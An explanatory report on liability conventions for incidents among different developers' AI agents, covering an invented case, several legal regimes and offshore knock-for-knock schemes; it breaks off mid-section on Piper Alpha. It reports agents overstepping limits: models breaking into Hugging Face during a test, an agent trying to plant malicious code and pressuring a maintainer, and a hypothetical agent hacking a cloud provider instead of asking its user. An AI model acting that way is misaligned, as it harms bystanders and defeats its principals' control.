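# Pre-agreed liability conventions for incidents between AI agents from different developers

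## What is a liability convention between AI developers?

A liability convention is an agreement among firms, made before anything goes wrong, on who will bear which losses. Here the term means a private contract that many companies can join, rather than a treaty between states. Offshore contractors, shipowners, insurers and banks have long divided losses by rules fixed in advance, some set by contract and some by law. As of early December 2026, no convention for incidents between different developers' AI agents appears to be in force, so any account of how one would work has to be inferred from these older industries, and parts of it may not apply to AI agents.

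Such a rule lets firms price the risk beforehand and avoid a long argument over blame. But a developer that knows it will never pay for the damage its agents do to others has less reason to prevent that damage.

### The parties and their losses

An agent here is an AI system that takes actions, such as ordering goods, paying bills or changing files, without a person approving each one. The developer is the firm that builds the agent or the model inside it. The operator is the firm that runs the agent. One company can be both, but a retailer might instead run a purchasing agent on a model it rents from another firm.

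Real chains can be longer than that. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* lists four parties who might share responsibility: the model's maker, the cloud provider, the company that customised and deployed the agent, and the user who gave it the task. In its example, from Australia, a user asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly bumped another customer to make room. That customer presumably had no agreement with the agent's developer.

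An incident is an event in which the actions of agents from at least two firms combine to cause a loss. The loss is an own loss if it falls on a firm that has signed the convention, and an outside loss if it falls on anyone else. A spoiled shipment, for example, could be either, depending on whether the firm that bears the loss has signed.

A firm is at fault if it took less care than it should have. Its fault share is the percentage of the blame for an incident that a court, arbitrator or other inquiry assigns to it. An AI system cannot have a fault share, because the law does not treat it as someone who can owe money.

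### An invented example

In this invented case, firm A develops and operates a buying agent, and firm B develops and operates a selling agent. A has signed a mandate, which is a record of what its agent may do or spend. Overnight, A's agent orders far too much from B's agent. B's agent ignores a stop message and keeps accepting orders, including some above the spending limit in A's mandate. By morning both firms have lost money, and so has a haulier that neither of them owns. A and B have signed a convention, but the haulier has not.

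| Who loses | Amount | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A, on orders above the limit | $500,000 | Own loss |
| Firm A, on orders within the limit | $100,000 | Own loss |
| Firm B | $200,000 | Own loss |
| The haulier | $100,000 | Outside loss |
| Total | $900,000 | |

A later inquiry puts fault at 25% for A, whose agent placed the orders, and 75% for B, whose agent kept taking them.

### What the haulier gets, and who ends up paying it

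People who ask who is liable for an AI agent often confuse what the firms owe the victim with how the firms divide that amount among themselves. A victim such as a haulier cares about the first question but has little reason to care about the second.

Developers can divide a loss between themselves through contribution or indemnity. Contribution is the right of a party that has paid a victim in full to recover part of the money from others who were also liable. An indemnity is a promise to reimburse another party for a loss, or for a claim that someone makes against it. Suppose the law allows the haulier to recover its whole $100,000 from A, and it does. The haulier keeps that money whatever A can recover from B. If A has a right of contribution in proportion to fault, it recovers $75,000 from B and bears the other $25,000. If B had promised A an indemnity against hauliers' claims, A recovers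 all $100,000. If the convention rules out any reimbursement for outside claims, A recovers nothing.

That holds only while the firms can pay. If B is bankrupt, A's right to $75,000 is worth little, and if both are bankrupt, the haulier will not be paid in full even with a convention in place. A convention also cannot cancel the haulier's claim, because two firms generally cannot waive a third party's rights.

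A convention can go much further with the $800,000 that A and B lost themselves. Each firm is both a victim and a possible payer, and both have signed, so the convention can decide whether A may claim anything from B at all.

### Why agents from different firms raise the problem

Two firms that plan to trade would normally agree in a contract who pays if a delivery goes wrong. In *AI liability enters the real world*, the law firm Penningtons discusses a July 2026 legal statement on AI harms under the law of England and Wales. The firm expects contract to remain the main way businesses allocate this risk. Where contractual protection is missing, it expects that disputes will probably be fought under the law of negligence.

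Agents can easily end up in that gap. Shared technical standards for exchanging messages, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, let an agent find another firm's agent and start dealing with it without either firm's lawyers knowing that the other firm exists. A seller's standard terms may cover some of these dealings, but the seller wrote them, and the firms never negotiated what happens when their agents misinterpret each other.

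The gap is hard to close one contract at a time because a hundred firms would need 4,950 two-party contracts to cover every possible pairing. A single convention would need only a hundred signatures.

Some losses also can't be traced to a single faulty component. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that interacting agents can produce harmful collective behaviour, such as collusion and coordination failures, that may not be predictable from the properties of each agent alone. They also point to the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for a result to which many parties contributed.

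Suppose a buying agent reorders whenever a confirmation is late, and a selling agent slows its confirmations whenever orders pile up. Each might work well with a less reactive agent, but together they fill a warehouse with unwanted stock. An engineer who tests either one alone may find nothing to fix. The case of A and B is easier because an inquiry can identify at least two things that B's agent did.

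Fault is harder to assign in longer chains of agents. Tomašev and colleagues describe a financial report produced by four agents: one coordinates, one gathers news and company filings, one extracts the figures and one analyses them. If four different firms ran those agents and the report was wrong, each firm could plausibly blame the agent before its own. However, the paper is a conceptual argument about large future networks of agents. It does not count losses that have already happened this way, and nobody knows how common they will be.

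### Two events of 2026

In two events in the summer of 2026, agents harmed or targeted outsiders, and nobody had agreed on a rule for liability. Neither event is an incident in the strict sense used here, because only one side's agents caused the trouble. They are still the closest thing to a public record of who pays.

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Its staff used their own AI tools to help analyse more than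 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face did not estimate the cost of the intrusion or the response, and when it published the disclosure on 16 July, it did not know whose agent was responsible.

Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agent was its own. Several of its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability, so OpenAI was both developer and operator. OpenAI later added that the models had also used four accounts on four other companies' services.

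Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reported that OpenAI used 3 million hours of processor time on its investigation. Experts she consulted valued that at between $4 million and $15 million, depending on the chips, with about $7 million as a safe estimate. Some of this may not be new spending, since OpenAI could have diverted the computing power from its research.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for a full public record of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither as of 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). Delangue wanted the computing power to build cyber defences across Hugging Face's user community, so the $100 million is a poor guide to what the intrusion cost. OpenAI did join the forensic work and give Hugging Face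 access to its models for defensive use. No payment from OpenAI to Hugging Face is publicly known, and neither company has announced a settlement.

So each firm seems to have borne its own costs, as it would have under a bear-your-own-loss rule. Nobody had agreed to such a rule, and the costs fell this way because Hugging Face asked for concessions and did not sue.

Dividing liability by fault would have been difficult from the start. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that the two companies' first accounts of how the agents got in were materially different. The companies may also have disagreed about who noticed the activity first. OpenAI wrote that its security team had spotted it internally, while ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI had been unaware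 of it until Hugging Face published.

On 29 September, a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face hack. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. In the terms used above, this is a claim of outside loss. In its complaint, the group accuses OpenAI of leaving others to bear the harms of its unsafe decisions. Its founder told Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, that he wants legal mechanisms that tie such harms to a responsible person or company. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". The group seeks a court order against further intrusions but no damages, and Hugging Face is not a party, so even a complete victory would not settle how two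 companies should split repair costs.

The other event took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test of hacking ability. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 unsanctioned actions by two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project. Dunton's (2026) *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* adds that the project's maintainer came under pressure to approve it. In an October follow-up, AISI identified the model in that case as Mythos 5.

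The Institute knew of no real-world harm, but the incident took up at least some of its own time and presumably some of the maintainer's. No compensation is publicly known in this case either.

This case is useful because it involved both a developer, Anthropic, and an operator, the Institute. AISI's *Incident Report* describes deliberately permissive test conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. Had the project suffered a real loss, Anthropic could reasonably have blamed the conditions, and the Institute could reasonably have blamed the model. A convention signed only by developers would not have settled that dispute, because the Institute would not have been a party to the convention.

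### Four families of rule

Nearly every scheme for dividing losses in advance belongs to one of four families, or mixes them.

- **Bear your own loss:** each signatory absorbs whatever it has suffered, whoever was at fault, an arrangement that offshore contractors call knock-for-knock.
- **Divide by fault:** someone works out each firm's fault share, and the firms split the losses in that proportion.
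- **Apply a fixed table:** the signatories draw up a list of typical situations with a set division for each, and after an incident they look up the one that fits.
- **Charge whoever skipped a required check:** the convention names the checks that each firm must make, such as comparing an order with the buyer's spending limit, and a firm that leaves one out pays for the losses that follow.

These rules depend on different facts. A and B need the finding of 25% and 75% only if they divide the loss by fault. If each bears its own loss, they could have avoided the cost of the inquiry. The $500,000 that A lost on orders above its limit belongs on a separate line in the table mainly because of the rule about checks, since B's agent could have refused those orders by looking at the mandate.

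## What does the law decide, and what can firms change by agreement?

If A and B had signed nothing, ordinary private law would decide who bears the $900,000. A court would look first at any contract the agents had made, then at negligence and, for a few kinds of harm, product liability. Few AI cases have reached the courts, so much of this is still based on lawyers' predictions of what judges will do.

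### Did the agents make a contract?

The largest loss in the invented case, A's $500,000 on orders above its limit, may depend on whether those orders bind A. If they do, A owes B the price.

The nearest precedent is *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 Singapore case about trading programs. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), discusses the case and draws on a working group of more than 20 lawyers, academics and company staff, including some from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and had failed to update some security credentials. Its software could no longer fetch outside prices, so B2C2's program sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine wanted to undo the trades on the ground of mistake, which required B2C2 to have known of the mistake when contracting. The majority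 asked what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the program. He knew of no mistake, so the trades stood. The dissenting judge would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have had to conclude that it was a gross error.

A would probably lose under the majority's test, since nobody at B knew in advance that A's agent would over-order. A would have a better chance under the dissent's test, depending on how absurd the orders looked. The Singapore group doubted that the majority's test suits agents built on language models, which can make choices their programmers never contemplated. But under the dissent's test, no firm could be sure that a deal would hold until a court had decided what was commercially reasonable.

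English law is no clearer. Whittaker points out in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the UK's main legal statement on AI harms does not cover how AI forms contracts. A convention could settle that question in a sentence. IMDA gives the example of a company whose staff review its agents' purchases once a week, so it writes a one-week right of reversal into its contracts.

### When is a firm negligent?

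A firm that sues another for negligence has to show that the other firm owed it a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable firm would have, and so caused a foreseeable loss.

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (July 2026), drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, is a legal statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers backed by the Ministry of Justice. It covers only unintended harm. The statement does not bind courts, but Mishcon de Reya predicts in *AI and liability* (2026) that judges will find it persuasive.

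The drafters concluded that English law can handle AI without a special regime. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), they think it "highly likely that a developer and/or deployer" would be liable for an AI's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. A deployer is roughly what this report calls an operator. The "and/or" leaves open which of the two would pay.

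Other parts of the statement suggest that the liable firm will often be the one closer to the customer. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, this is because the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for uses that it could not foresee or that others had not tested enough. By contrast, someone who builds a narrow tool, such as one for reading medical scans, can foresee how its errors might hurt people. The paper calls firms that build applications on general-purpose models a "squeezed middle" because they may be liable to their customers for a failure but have no matching claim against the model's developer.

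The drafters were less confident about multi-agent systems and highly autonomous agents, the cases that a convention between developers would exist to handle. At high levels of autonomy, courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable unless tort law develops. (Tort law covers civil wrongs outside contract, most commonly negligence.)

Causation is one difficulty. Courts normally ask whether the loss would have happened without the defendant's negligence (the "but for" test), which can be impossible to answer when nobody can reconstruct what an agent would otherwise have done. The final statement offers some help with an example, retold in *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026), of two waste plants, one run by people and one by an AI system. Both negligently discharge the same amount of waste into a river, and together they push the pollution over a threshold. A court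 could find that each materially contributed to the damage, even if neither caused it under the "but for" test.

The same reasoning might cover a buying agent and a selling agent that together fill a warehouse, but both waste plants were negligent. If two firms had tested their agents properly and neither could have foreseen the loop, neither would be liable, and in the statement's words "the risk of harm lies where it falls". Lavy, who led the drafting, acknowledged to the Law Gazette that people had asked about this "liability gap", in which a reasonable deployment still does harm. He considered the separate problem of proving causation more theoretical than real.

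When a surprising loss arises between two careful firms, English law already gives much the same result as a convention under which each firm bears its own losses. Such a convention would change the outcome mainly when somebody had been careless.

An older rule may matter more to the haulier. English courts rarely let a stranger recover purely financial loss in negligence, as opposed to injury or property damage, and American courts often apply the same rule. If the haulier lost money only because its lorries stood idle, it may have no claim against A or B. The $100,000 recovery assumed earlier would then need another basis, such as a contract with one of them.

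### A test case from Singapore

The Singapore group applied these rules to a case that resembles the Hugging Face intrusion. Alice asks her assistant agent to book a popular class that opens at midnight, and tells it to check with her before any sensitive or high-impact step. The agent needs details she keeps with a cloud provider whose service is down for maintenance, so it hacks the provider. The hack causes further downtime and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers lose money to identity theft. The agent's written reasoning shows that it would have consulted Alice, but assumed she was asleep and that the class might fill up.

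The provider and its customers would have trouble at nearly every step of a negligence claim. The company that sold Alice the agent had no relationship with them, and a court might hesitate to impose a duty of care towards everyone. The maker of the browser tool could argue that its tool did exactly what the agent selected. Even the agent's written reasoning is doubtful evidence, because it may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

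Members disagreed about foreseeability. Hacking a server is an extreme escalation from booking a class, so one could argue that nobody should have expected it. Others replied that everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, and that whoever releases one accepts the risk. The law usually requires a firm to foresee only the type of harm, not how it happens. A company may not expect its trading agent to steal from other people's accounts, but it can certainly expect the agent to lose money. This rule makes liability easier to establish, although the type of harm can be hard to separate from how it happens.

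The group accepted that the hack could have happened even if every firm in the chain had taken reasonable care. It therefore considered strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. The law could make several firms in the chain liable from the start and let the victim claim against any of them, or it could name one firm to pay first and recover from the others later. Some members liked strict liability because victims would no longer need to untangle the technology. Others objected that it would expose firms to open-ended losses and treat careful and careless developers alike. Possible compromises included capping damages and limiting claims to victims one or two steps removed from the agent.

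Singapore has adopted none of this, but firms would not need a new statute to agree that one of them pays first. A convention could name that firm and set the terms on which it recovers the money.

### Can a firm blame its agent?

In California, a firm can no longer escape liability by arguing that its AI acted by itself. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (AB 316, 2025) has barred this defence since 1 January 2026 for any defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* lists labour unions among the bill's supporters, and the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce among its opponents.

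Lawyers at Baker Botts call the ban "narrow but targeted". Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that another person or firm was at fault. In the invented case, B could not defend itself by saying that its selling agent had ignored the stop message on its own initiative, but it could argue that A had deployed a badly configured agent. Since these incidents always involve at least two firms, a defendant will nearly always be able to argue that another firm was at fault, and AB 316 does little to settle how the firms divide the loss.

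England has no such statute, though Penningtons Law expects English judges to be unimpressed by the same excuse.

### How do liable firms share the bill?

When two firms are liable for the same damage, the victim can often recover all of it from either one. Lawyers call this joint and several liability. It protects victims when one of the firms is bankrupt or hard to find. Some places have limited it. In California, a 1986 ballot measure made each defendant liable for only its own share of non-economic harm, such as pain and suffering, in cases decided by comparative fault. A victim there could still recover a purely financial loss like the haulier's in full from either firm, if both were liable for it.

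The firm that pays can then seek a contribution from others responsible for the harm. A&O Shearman's article cites an example from the UK statement in which a fault in another company's diagnostic tool harms a hospital patient. The NHS trust that runs the hospital may have to compensate the patient even if it took every reasonable precaution, because it cannot delegate its duty to keep patients safe. It could then claim against the tool's developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, which requires the court to set a share that is just and equitable given each party's responsibility.

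Firms can change this second step by agreement. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin note that a contract between the trust and the developer may limit or prevent the contribution claim, and the 1978 Act expressly leaves such clauses unaffected. But a convention that abolished contribution would leave the final bill with whichever firm the victim happened to sue, probably the richer one. An indemnity or a fixed split would be less arbitrary.

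The same fault shares can also determine what the two firms owe each other. Under contributory negligence, a claimant that was partly to blame recovers less. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the UK drafters' examples, which include a user who ignores warnings or fails to step in when errors first appear.

Suppose a court found both A and B negligent and allowed them to recover their financial losses. A lost $600,000 and was 25% at fault, so it could claim $450,000 from B. B lost $200,000 and was 75% at fault, so it could claim $50,000 from A. B would therefore pay A a net $400,000, leaving A to bear $200,000 of their combined $800,000 loss and B $600,000. If they had instead agreed to bear their own losses, A would bear $600,000 and B, the more careless firm, would bear $200,000, which is $400,000 less than it would without the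 agreement.

### What does the EU's new product law change?

From 9 December 2026, software, including AI, will count as a product under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but need not prove that anybody was careless. Strict product liability in England is narrower. It could cover an AI-enabled smart fridge but probably not AI supplied purely as software, according to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026). The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing this.

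The new European rules apply to products that firms place on the market or put into service after 9 December. Agents released earlier stay under the older rules, although a large enough update may count as a new product.

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) refers to damage to "natural persons", which in practice means injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses that money lost by an agent is not covered. So the directive would give A, B and the haulier nothing. Hugging Face could not have claimed under it either, and the directive probably would not have covered any model that OpenAI was testing before release.

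If the two agents had between them sent a patient the wrong drug, and both firms were liable for the same damage, Article 12 would make them jointly and severally liable, so the patient could claim the full amount from either. Article 15 would prevent either firm from using a contract to exclude or limit what it owed the patient. Article 14 would let the firm that paid pursue the other under national law.

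The directive lets a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its own product agree in advance not to seek recourse from that company if the software is defective. National law determines whether two large developers could do the same, so a convention covering all of Europe might need different wording for different countries.

Directives need national legislation to take effect, and Austria is late. According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), consultation on a draft closed on 12 November, and the government had still not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline. People generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until it becomes national law. An Austrian injured in the meantime might have to rely on the old law, interpreted as far as possible to match the directive, or seek damages from the state. It is unclear how many other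 countries will miss the deadline.

The English and European rules also treat software updates differently. The UK drafters think a developer that has actively issued updates to reduce a risk may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care. A&O Shearman's lawyers noted that this could discourage developers from issuing updates, but thought the danger of leaving a known fault unrepaired would outweigh that incentive. Under the directive, a manufacturer that still controls its software can be liable for failing to supply a security update, so a convention that made updates compulsory would fit easily with the European rule. In England, signatories might want the convention to state that issuing an update is not an admission of liability to other signatories, though this could not stop an outsider from relying on the update as evidence.

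The directive leaves a large gap in coverage for financial losses and harm to businesses. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses renewed calls for legislation after the year's agent incidents, some of which happened during testing. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament who usually support the Commission's president disagree about bringing the rules back. Because the law may change, any convention signed now would need an amendment procedure.

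### What can't firms sign away?

A and B cannot reduce the haulier's claim, because a contract normally binds only the people who made it (a principle called privity). But they could promise the haulier something extra, such as payment within 30 days. In England, a 1999 statute lets an outsider enforce a contract term meant for its benefit.

In two cases from the 1980s, English courts treated the same standard clause differently depending on who had suffered the loss. The clause made a firm that hired an excavator with its driver responsible for the driver's negligence. In *Phillips Products v Hyland*, the driver damaged the hirer's own building. The court found the clause unreasonable under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 and let the hirer recover from the excavator's owner. In *Thompson v T Lohan*, a driver's negligence killed a man, and his widow had already obtained damages from the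 owner. The court let the owner recover those damages from the hirer under the clause, because the widow had lost nothing by it.

In England, an agreement about losses to outsiders may be easier to enforce than one about the firms' own losses. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 bars a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and requires many other exclusions to be reasonable. In judging reasonableness, courts consider the parties' bargaining power, among other things. A convention that large developers negotiated with each other would probably pass. One that they drafted alone and imposed on small operators as a condition of access would be more likely to fail. IMDA notes that Singapore has a version of the same Act. German courts review standard terms in contracts between businesses as well as in consumer contracts, often strictly.

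Public policy also limits what firms can agree. California's Civil Code invalidates contracts that exempt a party from responsibility for its own fraud, wilful injury or violation of law. Texas and Louisiana restrict indemnities for a party's own negligence in oilfield contracts, although Texas exempts mutual indemnities backed by insurance. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a US court refused to let an indemnity cover punitive damages or civil penalties. The oilfield statutes do not apply to AI agents, but they show that legislators will sometimes override an agreement between companies if they think one side had no real choice. The Texas exception suggests that reciprocity and insurance make such agreements more acceptable.

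### Would competition law allow it?

The firms most likely to write a convention are rivals, and EU and US law both prohibit agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrict competition. Whittaker notes that the UK statement also leaves out competition claims, so developers would get no guidance on them.

An agreement on how signatories divide losses among themselves is easier to justify under antitrust law than an agreement on what they will offer their customers. If the leading developers all promised never to accept more than $1 million of liability to a customer, no customer could get a better offer by switching between them. Several states challenged a similar arrangement in *Hartford Fire Insurance v California* (1993), accusing insurers and reinsurers of conspiring to narrow the standard liability policies that businesses could buy. The US Supreme Court allowed parts of the case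 to proceed, even though insurers, unlike AI developers, have a statute that shields much of their business from antitrust law.

Rivals can also break competition law by agreeing on safety standards. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. A convention that listed the checks each agent must make would be useful, but it could well be illegal if it discouraged members from doing more.

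Exclusion is another risk. If most large buyers allowed their agents to deal only with signatories, a new developer that could not join would have few customers. The Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat standard terms as generally harmless when any competitor can help to draft them, anyone can use them and their use is voluntary. A liability convention can't meet the last condition because it has to bind its members, so open membership on published criteria would matter even more.

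Most of the world's ocean-going tonnage has liability cover from a group of mutual insurers that share large claims under a common agreement. The European Commission opened an investigation into the group's rules in 2010 and closed it two years later without finding an infringement. That is somewhat encouraging for firms that pool or divide losses, but the insurers had decades of evidence that ships needed more cover than a single insurer could provide, and AI developers would have to make their case without a similar record.

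### Contract or tort?

Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy and former White House adviser, argues that contracts should be the main way to allocate liability for AI. The UK drafters expect contracts to play a similar role in practice, at least within a supply chain. The Singapore group agreed that contracts are effective and efficient for setting expectations and dividing risks before anything goes wrong. Firms also usually know their own systems better than a judge, who might have to work out what a model would have done with different training.

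Advocates of tort law reply that bystanders never agreed to anything. The haulier in the invented case had no chance to negotiate, and neither did Hugging Face or the software maintainer whom an AI agent pressured to approve malicious code. An efficient bargain between two developers doesn't help bystanders, and it might harm them if developers who no longer pay for damage to each other become less careful in general.

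This objection seems decisive for outsiders' losses, but it has much less force against a convention that leaves outsiders' claims intact and only settles who reimburses whom. Tort law also protects bystanders less than its advocates might hope. As Alice's case showed, victims may struggle to establish a duty of care or prove what went wrong, and negligence law often doesn't cover financial losses. A convention that promised outsiders prompt payment could leave some of them better off than their existing rights do, though firms don't have to make that promise.

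The harder cases involve people who agreed to terms but had little choice. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses their AI agents cause. The Singapore group worried that every firm in the chain would disclaim responsibility in this way, leaving the end user with the burden. Large developers that deal with each other regularly can protect their own interests, but a small shop that runs a rented agent on standard terms can't. A convention negotiated only by developers could leave the shop with whatever losses they didn't want to bear.

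## How does knock-for-knock work?

Most offshore oil and gas contracts now contain a knock-for-knock clause. *Reviewing Knock for Knock Indemnities* (Saraceni and Summers, 2016) traces the idea to motor insurance in the early twentieth century. It spread offshore in the 1960s, when companies began exploring the North Sea for oil.

### Inside an offshore clause

Suppose an oil company hires a crane firm to work on its platform. The crane driver carelessly drops a load, which wrecks one of the oil company's pumps and injures one of its technicians. Under ordinary negligence law, the crane firm would probably have to pay for both.

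With a knock-for-knock clause, the oil company itself pays for the pump, because it has waived its right to claim. The technician has not waived hers, so she can still sue the crane firm. If she wins, the oil company reimburses the crane firm. The same rules apply in reverse, so if the oil company's staff carelessly wreck the crane, the crane firm has to replace it.

The clause therefore combines a waiver with an indemnity. The waiver, which lawyers also call a release, stops the two companies from suing each other over their own losses. The indemnity covers claims by people who never gave up their right to sue. Courts treat the two promises differently, which matters a great deal when someone has been grossly negligent.

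Each company makes both promises on behalf of a "group". Zulhafiz's *A Comparative Analysis on the Enforceability of Knock-for-Knock Indemnities* gives the usual definitions. A contractor's group includes its employees, affiliates and subcontractors, while the oil company's group often includes its partners and the other contractors it has hired in the area. If the injured technician had worked for one of those contractors, the oil company would still have reimbursed the crane firm.

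Each company insures the losses it has agreed to bear. The contract usually also requires insurers to give up subrogation, an insurer's right to take over its client's claim and sue whoever caused the loss. Otherwise the oil company's insurer might pay for the pump and then try to recover the money from the crane firm.

### Why contractors agree to it

Under knock-for-knock, each company bears the damage to its own property, even when another company causes it. An article in Energy Voice, an industry news site, attributes the practice to conditions offshore, where many contractors work close together around potentially explosive substances and any one of them could cause enormous damage. A small crane firm could never pay for a platform. If it were liable for the damage, it would have to leave the industry or buy insurance, which *Campbell v Conoco UK Ltd*, a note by the law firm CMS on a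 later case, says could be "prohibitively expensive".

If ten contractors each insured against destroying the same platform, the oil company would indirectly pay for much of that insurance through the contractors' higher prices, on top of its own policy, even though the platform can only be destroyed once. It is cheaper for the oil company to buy one policy, since it knows what the platform is worth and earns the most from it. The parties also avoid spending years arguing about who caused an accident.

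The last of these reasons probably applies to AI agents at least as strongly, because fault can be hard to establish when several agents interact. The insurance argument is less certain. Clifford Chance's *Offshore Decommissioning Contracts* (2023) notes that knock-for-knock is more attractive when it comes with effective insurance. Insurers have decades of experience with offshore platforms but very little with losses caused by autonomous agents, so a developer that agreed to bear its own losses might be unable to insure all of them.

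Trading losses also differ from offshore losses, because an explosion destroys things, whereas a bad trade often moves money from one firm to another. In *Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore case about trading programs, B2C2 gained from Quoine's mistake. A rule that each firm bears its own losses would have let B2C2 keep the gain. Offshore clauses were not designed for this problem, so trading agents would need a separate rule about when to reverse a transaction.

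### A deed for firms that have no contract

The oil company's contracts leave a gap because the crane firm and a scaffolding firm may work side by side on a platform without a contract between them. If the crane driver drops a load on the scaffolding, the scaffolding firm can sue the crane firm for negligence. Two firms whose AI agents meet through a shared protocol are in much the same position.

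The UK's Industry Mutual Hold Harmless scheme closes this gap for offshore contractors, and it is probably the closest existing model for a convention between AI developers. LOGIC, a non-profit industry body, runs it. CMS, which helped draft it, reports that the scheme began on 1 July 2002 with more than 90 firms, after a long consultation among oil companies and contractors. Some oil companies had already run similar schemes for single platforms or projects.

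A contractor joins by signing a short document called a deed of adherence, which immediately creates knock-for-knock terms with every other member. The terms cover injury to people, property damage and consequential loss, such as lost profits, with what CMS calls "a few exceptions". Chambers and Partners (2014) notes that the list of members is public. Membership later passed 900, according to the Aberdeen & Grampian Chamber of Commerce.

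Each version of the deed lasts about ten years. Energy Voice's *OGUK lauds companies for “tooling up”* reports that the first ran until 2011, and that its replacement extended the scheme to Irish waters and to more kinds of vessel. The current version runs from 1 January 2022 to the end of 2031, according to OEUK's *Offshore contractors urged to sign up to new industry liability allocation scheme* (2021). It also covers wind farms and other renewable energy, hydrogen, and carbon capture.

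Existing members had to sign again to join the 2022 version, and any that forgot would have lost their protection. LOGIC wrote to the existing members, but some of its contact details were probably out of date. A convention for AI agents could avoid such lapses by renewing membership automatically unless a firm withdrew. Ten years also seems too long to keep the same terms for agents whose abilities change every few months.

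A more specific agreement between two members overrides the deed. The UK government's *PILOT Supply Chain Code of Practice* describes the deed as applying where contractors have no other contract between them. This is sensible for contractors, whose lawyers know what they have signed. But a buying agent might automatically accept a seller's standard terms, and those terms could count as a more specific agreement. Sellers could then escape the convention by posting standard terms for agents to accept. To prevent this, the convention could require any overriding contract to mention it by name and carry a person's signature.

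Norwegian contractors usually manage without such a deed. Their contracts with the oil company define each group so widely that a contractor who sues another would end up paying its own claim. According to Chambers and Partners, if contractor A sues contractor B, B can recover the money from the oil company, which can then recover it from A, so A has no reason to sue. This depends on having a common client. Two trading agents often have none, although a marketplace that both firms use could play that role.

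### What happens to firms outside the deed?

A member has no protection against a contractor that hasn't joined. Even between members, the indemnity depends on the other firm's ability to pay. If the scaffolding firm goes bankrupt, it may be unable to reimburse the crane firm for an injured scaffolder's claim. The waiver for damaged scaffolding still works, because it requires no payment.

Waivers can also make things worse for outsiders. Saraceni and Summers discuss *Farstad v Enviroco*, which arose from a fire on a supply vessel in 2002. The vessel's owner sued the firm that had been cleaning its tanks. The firm blamed the vessel's charterer and sought a contribution from it. The UK Supreme Court rejected that claim in 2010. Under the Scottish statute, the firm could claim a contribution only from someone the owner could have sued, and the owner had agreed in the charter contract not to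 hold the charterer liable for damage to the vessel.

The same thing could happen with AI agents. Suppose a cloud company that had not signed the convention was partly to blame for A's losses. A could not sue B, but it could still sue the cloud company, perhaps for the full amount. Under a rule like the Scottish one, the cloud company could not recover B's share. So a convention can increase what an outsider pays, even though it cannot take away an outsider's claim. The signatories could fix this by each promising to reduce any claim it makes against an outsider by the other signatories' share of the fault.

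### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988 an explosion destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform off Aberdeen. CMS's *Caledonia North Sea Limited against British Telecommunications Plc and linked appeals* reports that 165 of the 226 people employed on the platform died, and that 134 of the dead worked for contractors. A contractor's employee had failed to secure a metal plate that closed off a pipe, and an employee of Occidental, the oil company in charge, had let oil and gas into the pipe.

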